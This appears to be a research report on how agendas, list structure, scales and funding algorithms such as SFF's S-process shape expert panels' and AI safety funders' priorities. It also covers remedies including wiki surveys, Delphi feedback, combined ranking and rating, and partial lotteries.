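For example, one target was option K, which eight other options would have beaten in a vote of all ten members. The researchers put K on a list of seven that included the pairwise winner, and gave the list to a subcommittee in which three of the five members liked K best. The other subcommittee received a list on which three of its five members preferred option N. Six of the ten members preferred K to N, so K would beat N in the final vote. K won all six times the researchers tried this.

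Across all the targets, the group chose the option the researchers wanted in 27 of 30 decisions. In a second version, only the chair of each subcommittee could second a proposal, so the organiser needed less information, mainly the chair's favourite. The group chose the target in 10 of 30 decisions, close to the 12 that theory predicted, because a chair who can block proposals still needs a majority to pass one.

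The technique depended on members voting sincerely, and 94.5% of the 1,505 votes were for the option the voter preferred. Of the other 83 votes, 60 were to keep the starting option, which everyone ranked last and had no chance of being chosen. Plott and Merlob think these voters may have been holding out for a better proposal.

After the sessions, 55% of participants called the first version fair and 80% thought its results reflected the group's preferences, compared with 15% and 25% for the version with powerful chairs. The first version seemed fairer even though it steered the group more successfully, apparently because no single person had a visible advantage. With only 20 participants, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is wide. Panellists' satisfaction with a procedure is therefore poor evidence that nobody steered it.

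The experiment's conditions also favoured the organiser. Participants couldn't talk, partitions hid their screens, and nobody could move to another subcommittee. Plott and Merlob warn that control may fail if members coordinate across subcommittees. Members of a real panel could do so during breaks.

### From paid students to expert panels

Payments determine what each participant wants before the meeting starts. Fiorina and Plott describe their committees' task as one of "making decisions rather than one of problem solving". Experts who rank AI risks, however, are partly solving a problem. Someone may arrive unsure whether model security matters more than capability evaluations and be persuaded by a colleague's good argument.

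That uncertainty could make the structure of a vote more important. In Fiorina and Plott's experiments, outcomes were more scattered when the payments were small, which suggests that weak preferences hold a group less firmly to any one outcome. Similarly, in Salant and Goodstein's theory, if members ignore small differences, more options can stay in place once adopted, so it matters more which one comes up first. An expert who finds two risks about equally serious may resemble a participant with a few cents at stake.

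Work on partition dependence shows that experts' opinions can also change with the form of the question. A grouping can affect only how people vote in the laboratory, but on a panel, a heading such as "practical safeguards" may also affect what members think of the items under it.

Discussion could instead make the agenda's structure less important. Dalkey found that the range of opinions in RAND's trials usually narrowed from one round to the next, and a panel that moves towards agreement is less likely to be split five to four on everything. Eavey and Miller's committees mostly chose the option with something for everyone, although the procedure favoured another. An expert panel might likewise refuse to follow an agenda if it notices that the agenda leads to an outcome few members want.

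There is little direct evidence that discussion helps. Limits on communication hardly changed the outcomes in Fiorina and Plott's committees, but no argument could have changed what the members were paid, so the experiment provides little evidence about persuasion. The managers in the study by Criscuolo and colleagues judged real proposals and discussed each one, yet the previous decision still affected the next award. That study tested the order of separate decisions, and a panel comparing options side by side may correct itself better.

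Uncertainty makes deliberate control harder. Plott and Merlob assume that the organiser has learned members' preferences, for example through interviews, and their technique needs a majority of the right people on each subcommittee. If two or three members change their minds during the meeting, the plan can fail. An organiser who collects scores in advance, or runs a Delphi survey before a final vote, knows much more about how each member is likely to vote.

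An agenda can decide the result even if nobody planned it to. A secretary who knows nothing about the panel's opinions still determines which items face each other in the final vote by sorting them into working groups by topic. The laboratory results make this a serious concern for closely divided panels whose members have mostly made up their minds. For panels still forming their opinions, the evidence is indirect. A fair test would give several panels of comparable experts the same briefing and discussion time, group the items differently for each, and repeat this often enough to separate the effect of the grouping from differences between panels.

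## How safety funders and advisory bodies set priorities today

Experimenters know the preferences of paid participants more exactly than anyone knows those of a real funder's advisers, but outsiders can study the funder's procedure if the funder publishes it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, describes its method in unusual detail. It planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform that opens much the same method to many funders at once.

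Two advisory exercises from 2026 concern AI security. RAND and the security company Irregular wrote an agenda, which Irregular summarises in *Introducing AI Security Priorities*. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) is the programme of a meeting held at the request of the US National Science Foundation.

| Body | Who writes the list | Order of items | What the experts give | How answers become priorities | What is public |
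|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Applicants, after a filter | Not stated | The value of each further dollar to an applicant | Software spends the budget step by step | Most grants, with amounts, and most evaluators' names |
| Lightcone Commons | Applicants and evaluators | Not stated | The order in which they would fund projects | Funders split the cost of projects they both want | The method and some evaluators' names |
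| Irregular and RAND | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Two separate top tens | The agenda |
| National Academies | Organisers choose the session topics | Order of the sessions | Comments, with no scores or votes in the programme | Moderators' takeaways, then discussion | Programme and speakers |

### Who gets into SFF's round

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and calls its evaluators "recommenders". The fund and Tallinn draw up a list of candidate recommenders and invite them. According to a reply under *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a round usually has six to twelve recommenders, three to six of whom have served before.

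Applicants supply the list of options, but they are guaranteed a place in the round only if they receive a speculation grant, a smaller and faster award from one of 30 to 40 people whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. A recommender can add an application that lacks one, though this is rare. The fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure doesn't show how many applicants were excluded for lack of a grant, because most of their applications were never evaluated.

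The 2026 main round has three tracks. The Main Track has six recommenders and an estimated $10 million to $20 million, while the Freedom and Fairness Tracks each have three recommenders and $2 million to $4 million. Separate rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

Headings like these can affect how a budget is divided, as the experiments on partition dependence showed, and two of them overlap. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Freedom Track seeks to prevent concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track includes resistance to monopolies in advanced AI. A project on concentrated power could fit either. SFF reduces the problem by letting applicants flag both tracks and letting every recommender in the main round evaluate every eligible application.

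### How the algorithm spends the money

Recommenders describe how the value of money to each applicant changes as the applicant receives more, and software works out the grants from these descriptions. Recommenders don't vote on applications or propose grants of a fixed size.

1. For each application they evaluate, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve can stay level or fall, but it can't rise.
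2. Tallinn draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar.
3. The software gives the next $1,000 to the recommender whom Tallinn's curves value most at that point. It then passes the money to the application that this recommender's curves value most.
4. The software moves along the curves to take account of the new total and repeats the last step until the budget runs out.

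Recommenders can revise their curves until the end of their final meeting. In 2025, Tallinn could also adjust the amounts afterwards.

In a small example round, two recommenders, Ann and Ben, judge three projects, one each on interpretability, capability evaluations and model security. The funder has $600,000 and trusts them equally, so they take turns, starting with Ann. Each turn is worth $100,000 to keep the example short. The table shows how much each recommender values the first, second and third $100,000 for each project.

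| Project | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Evaluations | 7, 5, 3 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Security | 5, 4, 3 | 9, 7, 5 |

Ann gives her first $100,000 to interpretability, which she values at 10, and Ben gives his to security, which he values at 9. They choose the same areas on their second turns, valuing the next $100,000 at 8 and 7. Ann would value a third $100,000 for interpretability at 6, so she gives her last $100,000 to evaluations, which she values at 7. Ben values a second $100,000 for evaluations at only 4, so he gives his last $100,000 to security. The final grants are $200,000 for interpretability, $100,000 for evaluations and $300,000 for security.

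Ben thinks the interpretability project is worthless, but he has no way to vote against it. The software also compares Ann's numbers only with one another, so doubling all of them would not change the result. This keeps generous scorers from having more influence than strict ones, which few panels that average scores do.

Ann can still gain by misreporting. Suppose she enters zeros for evaluations, expecting Ben to pay for them. Her last turn then goes to interpretability, and Ben, seeing that evaluations have no funding, gives them $100,000. Interpretability ends up with $300,000 and security with $200,000. The grants are worth 40 instead of 37 by Ann's real values, and 22 instead of 27 by Ben's.

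This trick requires Ann to predict Ben's curves and the size of his budget. In SFF's round, recommenders learn only at the end how much money each of them will direct. They also discuss their curves with one another, so a sudden zero for a good project would look odd. Mowshowitz, who has served as a recommender four times, thinks some gaming is possible but would be obvious to the others (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026).

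### What a curve can get wrong

The S-process avoids the arbitrary numbering of five-point scales, but recommenders have to express their opinions as a curve. In the original version of the software, they entered three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money becomes worthless, and how much the line between those points bends. The line was straight by default.

With a straight line, the grant depends heavily on how much the applicant could supposedly spend. Let v be the value of the first dollar, L the amount at which money becomes worthless, and c the value at which the recommender's budget runs out. The applicant then receives

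grant = L × (1 − c ÷ v)

If v is 10 and c is 4, an applicant who could use up to $200,000 gets $120,000, and one who could use up to $400,000 gets $240,000, although the recommender values the first dollar to both equally. Applicants therefore benefit from making a credible case that they could spend more. Recommenders who notice this can correct for it by bending the curve.

Some recommenders evidently found the curves difficult. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round describes an experienced colleague whose curves initially showed no benefit from giving any applicant more than $1.7 million. The colleague raised the limit for some applicants after an objection. Another recommender, who thought the story might be about them, replied that the limit made more sense in context. The limit may not have affected many grants, since only one of the amounts SFF published in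 2025 exceeded $1.7 million.

Applicants can request part of their funding as a pledge to match outside donations, which causes another difficulty. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the algorithm gave these applicants a boost because their grants would bring in money from others. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended that year. *SFF is very suboptimal* suggests that several recommenders in 2026 may have left the settings for these pledges at their default values, which could be wrong in the same direction for all of them.

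### One enthusiast is enough

Most panels look for agreement, but the S-process mainly rewards strong support from individual recommenders. An application can succeed if one recommender with enough money values it highly, even if everybody else would give it nothing. This helps unusual ideas that would score poorly if ratings were averaged, but it also gives weak applications more chances of being funded.

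Suppose twelve recommenders make independent errors. If each has a 10% chance of overrating a particular bad project, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. If each has a 30% chance of recognising an unusual good project, the chance that at least one will is almost 99%. Discussion can lower the first figure if colleagues point out the mistake, but they may also talk someone out of a good idea.

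The 2025 results show how much individual recommenders matter. SFF had estimated how much each track would distribute, but the estimates were not limits.

| Source of the recommendation | Estimate | Recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track, 6 people | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track, 3 people | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
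| Fairness Track, 3 people | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Simulated average recommender | – | $3.58 million | – |

Applications that had flagged only the Freedom Track received $1.11 million in total, so the track's recommenders spent most of their money elsewhere. The choice of recommenders, and how much Tallinn trusted each one, affected how much went to each subject much more than the labels did. Recommenders on the Freedom Track proposed $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, while those on the Main Track proposed $46,000.

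The simulated recommender in the last row is a partial remedy. Its curves are the average of all the recommenders' curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. It can support projects that many people like moderately, as a longer shortlist did for model security on the nine-member panel. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 through this simulated recommender. Most of that grant was a matching pledge, though, so the boost for pledges may also have helped.

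Recommenders also have to impress the person whose money they direct. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* predicts that they will favour arguments and projects the funder will like, perhaps more than foundation staff do, because they compete openly for influence. Habryka replies that competition produces criticism, whereas employees of a foundation share a reputation and so have reason to defend one another's judgments.

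### Two hundred applications

The S-process is probably most exposed to the effects of reading too much in too little time. SFF asked the 2026 recommenders to skim about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before, and to form opinions on at least 50. It expected this to take 30 hours. Even if they had spent all 30 hours on 50 applications, with no meetings, they would have had 36 minutes for each.

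The first pass was much quicker. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, recommenders had one hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in investigating each from 0 to 4, which left 18 to 24 seconds per application. These scores don't determine the grants, but an application that interests nobody is unlikely to get a generous curve later.

SFF's organisers replied that recommenders divided the closer evaluations among themselves. They also said they had fixed a software fault, which affected three applications, within a day. They did not dispute the time allowed for the first pass. Mowshowitz, who defends the S-process overall, reports regularly spending more than 30 hours, sometimes several times that, and says the 2026 round was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications.

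SFF's guidance doesn't state the order in which recommenders see applications. If they all start at the same end of the same list, applications at the other end may get less attention from the whole panel. Recommenders with only seconds to judge an application can also do so more easily if they already know the organisation, which may favour established applicants.

Drawing curves offers some protection afterwards. Recommenders can return to an earlier application and compare it with later ones, whereas the research panel that Criscuolo and colleagues studied settled each case before moving to the next. The software also identifies the applications on which recommenders disagree most, so that they can discuss those first, though it can't reveal disagreement about an application that nobody has read properly.

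### The same curves with a larger budget

Curves can show what to fund at several budgets, whereas a shortlist covers only one. SFF used the curves to calculate what more money would have funded in 2025. The table shows four of the recipients from the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

| Recipient | If the budget rose by $5 million | If the budget rose by $15 million |
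|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| Manifold for Charity | $580,000 | $780,000 |
| Model Evaluation and Threat Research | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |

SecureBio would receive the most from an extra $5 million, but Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would receive the most from an extra $15 million. Neither ranking is wrong, because each applies to a different amount of money.

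Tallinn's curves for the recommenders covered only the first $5 million, so for the larger simulation SFF assumed that the other $10 million would be divided among the recommenders in the proportions those curves implied.

### Many funders and one platform

Lightcone Commons grew out of software that Habryka's team helped develop for SFF. Its first round was to recommend about $20 million in grants by late October 2026. Besides Tallinn, the expected funders included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants on AI risk. A fund that joins can keep its own way of choosing projects and submit the result as a ranking.

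Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders can rank evaluators the same way. When two funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If two funders with equal budgets want to give a project up to $100,000 and $150,000 respectively, each pays $50,000 of the first $100,000, and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

The first funder could save $50,000 by leaving the project out, since the second would then cover the full $150,000. Two features discourage this. All funders and evaluators can see funding orders by default, and whenever one funder makes a change, the others may respond. The round ends only when everyone approves their grants. Habryka, an organiser, thinks it very unlikely that the changes will repeat in an endless cycle, but would arrange a compromise or remove a funder from the round if they did.

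The platform drops several parts of SFF's process, including the speculation-grant filter, the special tracks, the boost for matching pledges and the requirement to skim every application. That makes the workload manageable and removes some of the headings and defaults that could skew the result. But if evaluators read only what interests them, each project may have few judges, and some may have none.

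Staff ratings may partly determine which applications evaluators read. A screening team reads every application as it arrives, and evaluators see several one-to-five-star ratings from Lightcone staff. A commenter asked whether the staff's criteria would direct much of the money. They could, because an evaluator who sees two stars before opening an application is anchored by that rating and may never open the application.

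Evaluators also receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so an evaluator who steers $1 million earns $20,000. The fee pays them for work that SFF's recommenders often had too little time to do. It also gives evaluators a financial reason to appeal to the largest funders.

### Foundations with permanent staff

Most foundations keep largely the same panel from one year to the next. A donor chooses an organisation, gives it general directions and lets its staff decide the details. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has worked this way with much of Dustin Moskovitz's money.

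Permanent staff can follow an applicant for years, attach conditions to grants and fund sensitive work privately, as *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out. They can also decide that a project should exist and look for someone to run it, so the funder proposes projects as well as choosing among them. SFF has tried this on a smaller scale. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund set up an Initiative Committee in 2024 that makes grants without receiving applications.

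Calls for proposals fall between the two approaches. In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited technical safety research in 21 named areas. Researchers whose work fits none of the areas in such a call may not apply, so the call can shape the options before reviewers score them. But a published list lets outsiders see what a funder was looking for, which they can't do when staff approach researchers privately.

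### Two rankings instead of one

Irregular and RAND drew on more than 20 experts from AI companies, other industry, government and universities. Their agenda groups priorities under four themes: policy foundations, cooperation between government and industry, technical security, and the control of AI agents under attack. It lists the ten most important areas and, separately, the ten most cost-effective.

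The areas listed as most cost-effective are shared tools, assessment methods and ways to respond to incidents. Those listed as most important tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, such as work to make confidential computing (which protects data while a computer is processing it) widely usable. Many of them are also among the hardest to carry out.

Separate lists keep expensive security work from dropping in rank as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' combined ranking, and they let readers choose according to their budgets. Suppose one project costs $50 million and prevents $100 million of damage, while another costs $1 million and prevents $10 million. The second is five times as cost-effective, and a small foundation can afford only that one. A government with $60 million could fund both, and would lose most of the benefit if it considered only cost-effectiveness.

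The agenda still depends on how its authors divided the subject and on the cut-off at ten. An area ranked eleventh for both importance and cost-effectiveness appears on neither list, though it may be a better choice than one ranked tenth for importance and last for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's summary doesn't explain how the experts scored the areas or who wrote the original list, so its readers can't judge how close the eleventh area came.

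### Priorities from a two-day meeting

The National Academies meeting in April 2026 was meant to inform research programmes on AI security. Its agenda opened with talks on why the subject is urgent, followed by sessions on the definition of AI security, threats, the use of established security methods, AI agents, and evaluation. In the final session, moderators were to report their main takeaways before everyone discussed research priorities.

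This procedure is most sensitive to the choice of topics. Each of the five topics had between 100 and 120 minutes and a moderator who could carry its conclusions into the final session. A topic without its own session, such as the supply chain for AI chips, was discussed only if somebody raised it. The final session lasted 50 minutes, so a five-minute report from each moderator would take half of it and leave too little time to compare many proposals.

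The moderators also had to decide which of several dozen comments counted as takeaways. The programme lists no vote, score or rule for choosing among them. However, the organisers reserved time in every subject session for people in the room and online to add ideas, so the invited panellists did not control the list alone. Without a vote, the process avoids the problems of scales and voting orders, but outsiders cannot tell a widely shared priority from one that a persuasive speaker championed.

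### Lists fixed in official texts

Some lists of risks have consequences even though they don't rank the risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI systems; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These companies must also look for other systemic risks.

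The open-ended duty guards against omissions, but a company has to assess the four named risks whatever it thinks of them, while somebody has to make a case for assessing any other, such as concentrated power. Companies have more time than Schuman and Scott's respondents did, and they have a legal incentive to look beyond the list, though they also bear the expense of dealing with whatever they find.

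Advisory reports can set priorities through their scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Unlike the 2025 edition, it has no separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright or environmental harm. The narrower scope lets the writers examine fast-changing risks more thoroughly, and other bodies already study many of the rest. But a government that used the report as its list of AI risks would never compare bias with cyberattacks.

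## Ways to make a priority-setting exercise robust

Any funder or advisory body that questions a panel must choose a list, an order and a scale, but it can test which of the panel's priorities depend on those choices. A priority is robust if it stays near the top when the organiser makes a reasonable change to the procedure. Each remedy below addresses only some procedural effects.

| Remedy | Effect it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
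|---|---|---|---|
| Open nominations before a closed list | Missing items | Screening the suggestions | Duplicates, and risks nobody thinks of |
| Recounts with categories merged or split | Vote splitting and clones | Some staff time | Partition dependence |
| A separate random order for each panellist | Position and sequence effects | Almost nothing online | Fatigue, and noise in small panels |
| Private scores before discussion, no funding decisions until the end | Conformity, and the pull of the last approval | A later decision | Biases that all reviewers share |
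| Two answer formats, both published | Scales and shortlist lengths | Under an hour per reviewer | Misreporting |
| A published table of pairwise majorities | Voting orders and point schemes | Nothing, once rankings exist | Cycles, which it reveals but can't resolve |
| Intervals for ranks | Chance differences between close items | Some statistical work | Errors that run in one direction |

### Open nominations and wiki surveys

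An organiser can combine open questions with a closed list by collecting nominations and then letting people vote on them. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, describe a way to do both at once. A pairwise wiki survey asks one question and shows each respondent two possible answers at a time. Respondents pick one or say they can't decide, and continue for as long as they like. They can also add their own answers, which later respondents see once the organiser approves them.

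The New York City Mayor's Office used this method in 2010 and 2011 to gather ideas for a greener city, starting with 25. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and proposed 464 more ideas, and the office accepted 244 of them. Respondents proposed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. In an education survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, respondents proposed seven of the top ten.

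Respondents supplied 91% of New York's final list but only eight of the top ten ideas, so these results don't mean that their ideas were better. Salganik and Levy found that respondents' ideas scored lower on average than the office's own but varied more, and a large, varied pool contains more very high and very low scores. Nine reviewers nominating topics among themselves would gain much less than a funder that asks hundreds of researchers.

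An idea's score, from 0 to 100, is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. If everyone has a fixed ranking, this equals the Borda count as a percentage of its maximum, so adding a slightly worse copy of an idea can raise its score, as it can under the Borda count. Whoever removes duplicates therefore has some power over the result. New York's office rejected 220 suggestions as duplicates or unsuitable.

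The software chooses the pairs, which makes it hard for respondents to promote a favourite. If pairs came up at random from New York's 269 ideas, a respondent would see any given idea about once in 135 votes. With 40 ideas it would be once in 20, so the protection is weaker for a small panel with a short list. The site also shows the results on a separate screen, so people don't see the current scores as they vote.

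Wiki surveys are useful before a call for proposals, when a funder wants to know which topics it has overlooked. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) develops a related idea, using language models to build the grouping and ranking of open answers into the survey.

### Recounting and reordering the list

An organiser who has the individual ballots can merge two overlapping items without asking the panel again. In a ranking, the merged item takes the higher of the two places on each ballot. In a shortlist, it gets one vote from everyone who named either item. A broad item can't be split in the same way, because a ballot doesn't show how the panellist would have ranked its parts. If the right division is in doubt, it is better to ask about the narrower items and merge them afterwards.

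Merging can't undo partition dependence, because panellists had the original list in front of them when they answered. To measure it, the organiser has to give each half of the panel a different list. Nine reviewers are too few for this. The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues could be split into halves of 136, enough to detect a shift of about 10 percentage points in an item that a quarter of them choose. Such a test would easily find shifts as large as the 34 and 45 points in the charity and financial aid experiments. It could miss a shift of five points, which would still change the order of many lists.

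After their trial of section order, Brookes and colleagues advised organisers to pilot their surveys and consider randomising the order of the items. They did not test a random order.

When a panel is small, random reading orders can give some proposals more early positions than others. If nine reviewers each read 40 proposals in a random order, there is a 62% chance that at least two of them start with the same proposal. The organiser can instead draw orders in which no proposal is among the first four for more than one reviewer. This is possible because the nine reviewers have 36 such places between them, fewer than the 40 proposals.

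### Scoring before talking

Private scores record what each panellist thought before hearing the others. If nobody makes a funding decision until every item has a score, panellists can also correct their early scores.

Some evidence suggests that little is lost by postponing the discussion. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which two randomly formed panels judged the same 65 proposals. The panels agreed no better after discussion than the averages of their members' earlier scores did. In another study, which imitated US National Institutes of Health panels, discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but moved the panels further apart, as one would expect if members were adjusting to their colleagues more than to the proposals.

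Discussion can still correct misreadings of a proposal. It takes everyone's time at once, so it makes sense to reserve it for proposals whose outcome is uncertain, and to collect private scores again afterwards.

### Whether Delphi rounds help

Delphi surveys replace discussion with anonymous feedback. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, tested whose scores that feedback should include, using surveys about three kinds of surgery. In the second round, half the participants saw only how their own group, patients or professionals, had scored each item, while the other half saw both groups' scores separately. The table shows how often patients and professionals then agreed on whether to keep or drop an item.

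| Surgery | Saw own group's scores | Saw both groups' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Cancer of the oesophagus | 65% | 78% |

Participants changed about as many scores whether or not their feedback included the other group's view, but seeing that view affected the direction of the changes. Depending on the survey and the group, between 3% and 22% of items stayed on the list under only one of the two kinds of feedback.

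Closer agreement doesn't show that the list improved, because there is no correct list to compare it with. Patients initially rated the importance of passing blood after bowel surgery at 7 out of 9 on average, and professionals rated it 5. Among patients who then saw both averages, 55% called it essential, compared with 79% of those who saw only the patients' average. Those who saw both may have learned something from the professionals or merely deferred to them.

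MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues (2018), in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, found no clear difference between feedback from participants' own group, from both groups separately and from everyone combined. Their survey covered 79 outcomes of prostate cancer treatment, and agreement on which to keep was between 84% and 92% in all three arms. They suggest that feedback had little effect because participants already agreed so much at the start.

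Participants also drop out when a survey has repeated rounds. Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, randomly assigned 222 parents, health workers and researchers to one of two surveys about treating brain injury in newborns. One had three rounds, and the other was a real-time Delphi, in which participants saw the other answers as soon as they scored an item and could change their score at any time. Only 54% completed all three rounds, while 83% completed the real-time version, which also took 14 weeks instead of 20.

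The two surveys classified 25 of the 92 outcomes differently (the abstract says 26). For 17 of these, only the real-time group agreed to include the outcome. Neither group agreed to include an outcome that the other agreed to exclude, so the differences lay near the thresholds. Most people in the real-time survey never changed a score. Among those who did, later recruits moved closer to the group's average than earlier ones.

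These trials support using feedback to show groups where they differ, but they give no reason to think that a third round produces better priorities than a first. An organiser who runs several rounds should also publish the first-round results, so readers can see how much of the consensus existed before anyone saw the group's answers.

### Scoring, then ranking

Asking the same people in two formats tests whether a priority depends on the scale. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises reviews for research funders, tried this in 2020. *A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for a panel of 12 reviewers and 28 proposals. The panel discussed the proposals and scored them from 1 to 5, to one decimal place. Once the scores were final, the reviewers were asked to rank the six proposals they most wanted funded, about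 twice as many as the funder was likely to support, and ten of them did.

A statistical model, the Mallows-Binomial, then estimated one quality value per proposal by finding the values that best fit both the scores and the rankings. The resulting order was close to the order by average score, but it broke two ties and moved one proposal below three others with slightly worse averages.

The rankings had more effect on how certain the order looked. The table shows the estimated probability that each of the three leading proposals belonged in first place.

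| Proposal | Scores only | Scores and rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.7% | 57.6% |
| 19 | 0.2% | 32.8% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 9.6% |

Relying on the scores would have made a funder with money for one grant far too confident, but a funder with money for three could have relied on them safely, because each of these proposals had at least a 99.8% probability of belonging in the top three.

Reviewers could see the panel's average scores while they ranked, so the two formats were not independent. An organiser who wants to check the scores against the rankings should hide the averages until all the rankings are in.

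*Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) analysed 3,156 applications to Canada's main health research funder. Reviewers scored their applications, then adjusted the resulting order and broke any ties. In the first phase, 84% of reviewers had to break at least one tie. Reliability, the share of variation that comes from the applications and not from the reviewers, was 0.54 for scores and 0.59 for ranks in the first phase, which judged applicants' records. In the second phase, which judged research plans, it was 0.25 for scores and 0.38 for ranks.

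Ranking therefore helped most where scores were least reliable. Part of the gain may come from reviewers taking a second look, since they always scored applications before ranking them. Ranking also removes differences in strictness, because a harsh reviewer and a generous one both have to put one application first. Both formats still penalised early-career researchers.

### Intervals for ranks and partial lotteries

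Suppose nine reviewers score 40 proposals from 1 to 6, and the averages run evenly from 2 to 5. Neighbours in the ranking then differ by about 0.08 points. If reviewers' scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.47. The higher-scoring neighbour is actually better only about 56% of the time, so the scores give little support for a sharp cutoff between tenth and eleventh place.

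Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, propose a way to show this uncertainty. Their model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + proposal's quality + reviewer's strictness + random error

The method uses the scores to estimate how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is at least as good. If one rival has a 40% chance of being at least as good, another has a 10% chance, and the rest have almost no chance, the expected rank is about 1.5.

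The funder draws a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. It then calculates a 50% credible interval for each proposal's rank, meaning a range that has an even chance of containing the true rank. It funds proposals whose interval lies above the line and rejects those whose interval lies below it. It chooses by lottery among those whose interval crosses the line, unless it has enough money to fund them all.

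Heyard and colleagues applied the method to five panels that had judged fellowship applications in 2020. Three needed no lottery. The medical panel had 14 proposals under discussion and money for seven. The method selected five for funding, rejected five and left four to a draw for the last two grants. The science and engineering panel also had four proposals left to a draw for two grants.

The lotteries are small partly because the foundation, for political reasons, chose a 50% interval to limit the size of the random groups. A 95% interval would have sent more proposals to the lottery.

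Heyard and colleagues also simulated panels of 10 reviewers judging 50 proposals of known quality. Compared with simple averages, their model reduced the mean squared error of the ranks from 4.3 to 3.7, so the typical error fell from about 2.1 places to 1.9. The model is therefore only slightly better at ordering proposals. Its main benefit is the interval, which averages alone don't provide.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, argue that a funder who fully trusts a model's probabilities has no reason to hold a lottery. A lottery's expected value is an average of the expected values of the fixed selections it chooses among, so at least one of those selections must do at least as well. A lottery makes sense if the funder doesn't trust the probabilities and wants to avoid the worst case.

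Their own method, MERIT, needs only a range for each proposal, such as the span from its lowest to its highest score. If two ranges overlap, it assumes that either proposal could be the better one. It then sets each proposal's chance of selection to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals selected under the least favourable true order.

They also show that the Swiss rule can reduce a proposal's chance of funding when the budget grows. Suppose a funder with one grant finds two proposals whose intervals cross the funding line, so each has a 1 in 2 chance. A second grant lowers the line, and if five intervals now cross it, each proposal's chance falls to 2 in 5. The basic version of MERIT can have the same problem.

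Other funders, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, use simpler lotteries that draw at random from all proposals above a quality threshold. This reduces argument, but it can reject a proposal that every reviewer ranked first while funding one that barely passed.

Another way to fill the last places is a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer save a proposal that the others would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used one since 2017. The S-process has a similar effect, since one recommender's enthusiasm can be enough. Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected, comparing how well different rules picked the papers that were later cited most. When the extra places equalled 10% of the accepted papers, choosing by average score beat choosing by strong support from a single reviewer by 7.75 percentile points,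 and the single-reviewer rule did about as well as a lottery.

Citations are a poor measure of safety research that few people work on, and Wang could trace them for only about 70% of the rejected papers. These reviewers also didn't spend scarce tickets, and having to do so might have made them choose more carefully. Even so, the result puts the burden of proof on funders who expect lone supporters to spot what averages miss.

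### What agreement between wordings is worth

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used different questions about AI. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied much more with the question, as three surveys from 2026 illustrate.

| Survey | What it asked about | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
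| Pew Research Center | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* | AI's impact on society today | 35% | 10% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* | Effects on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% |

Readers can rely on this agreement to tell which view is more common, but not by how much, because the lead ranges from 25 to 43 points. Pew also offered a middle answer, which 37% chose.

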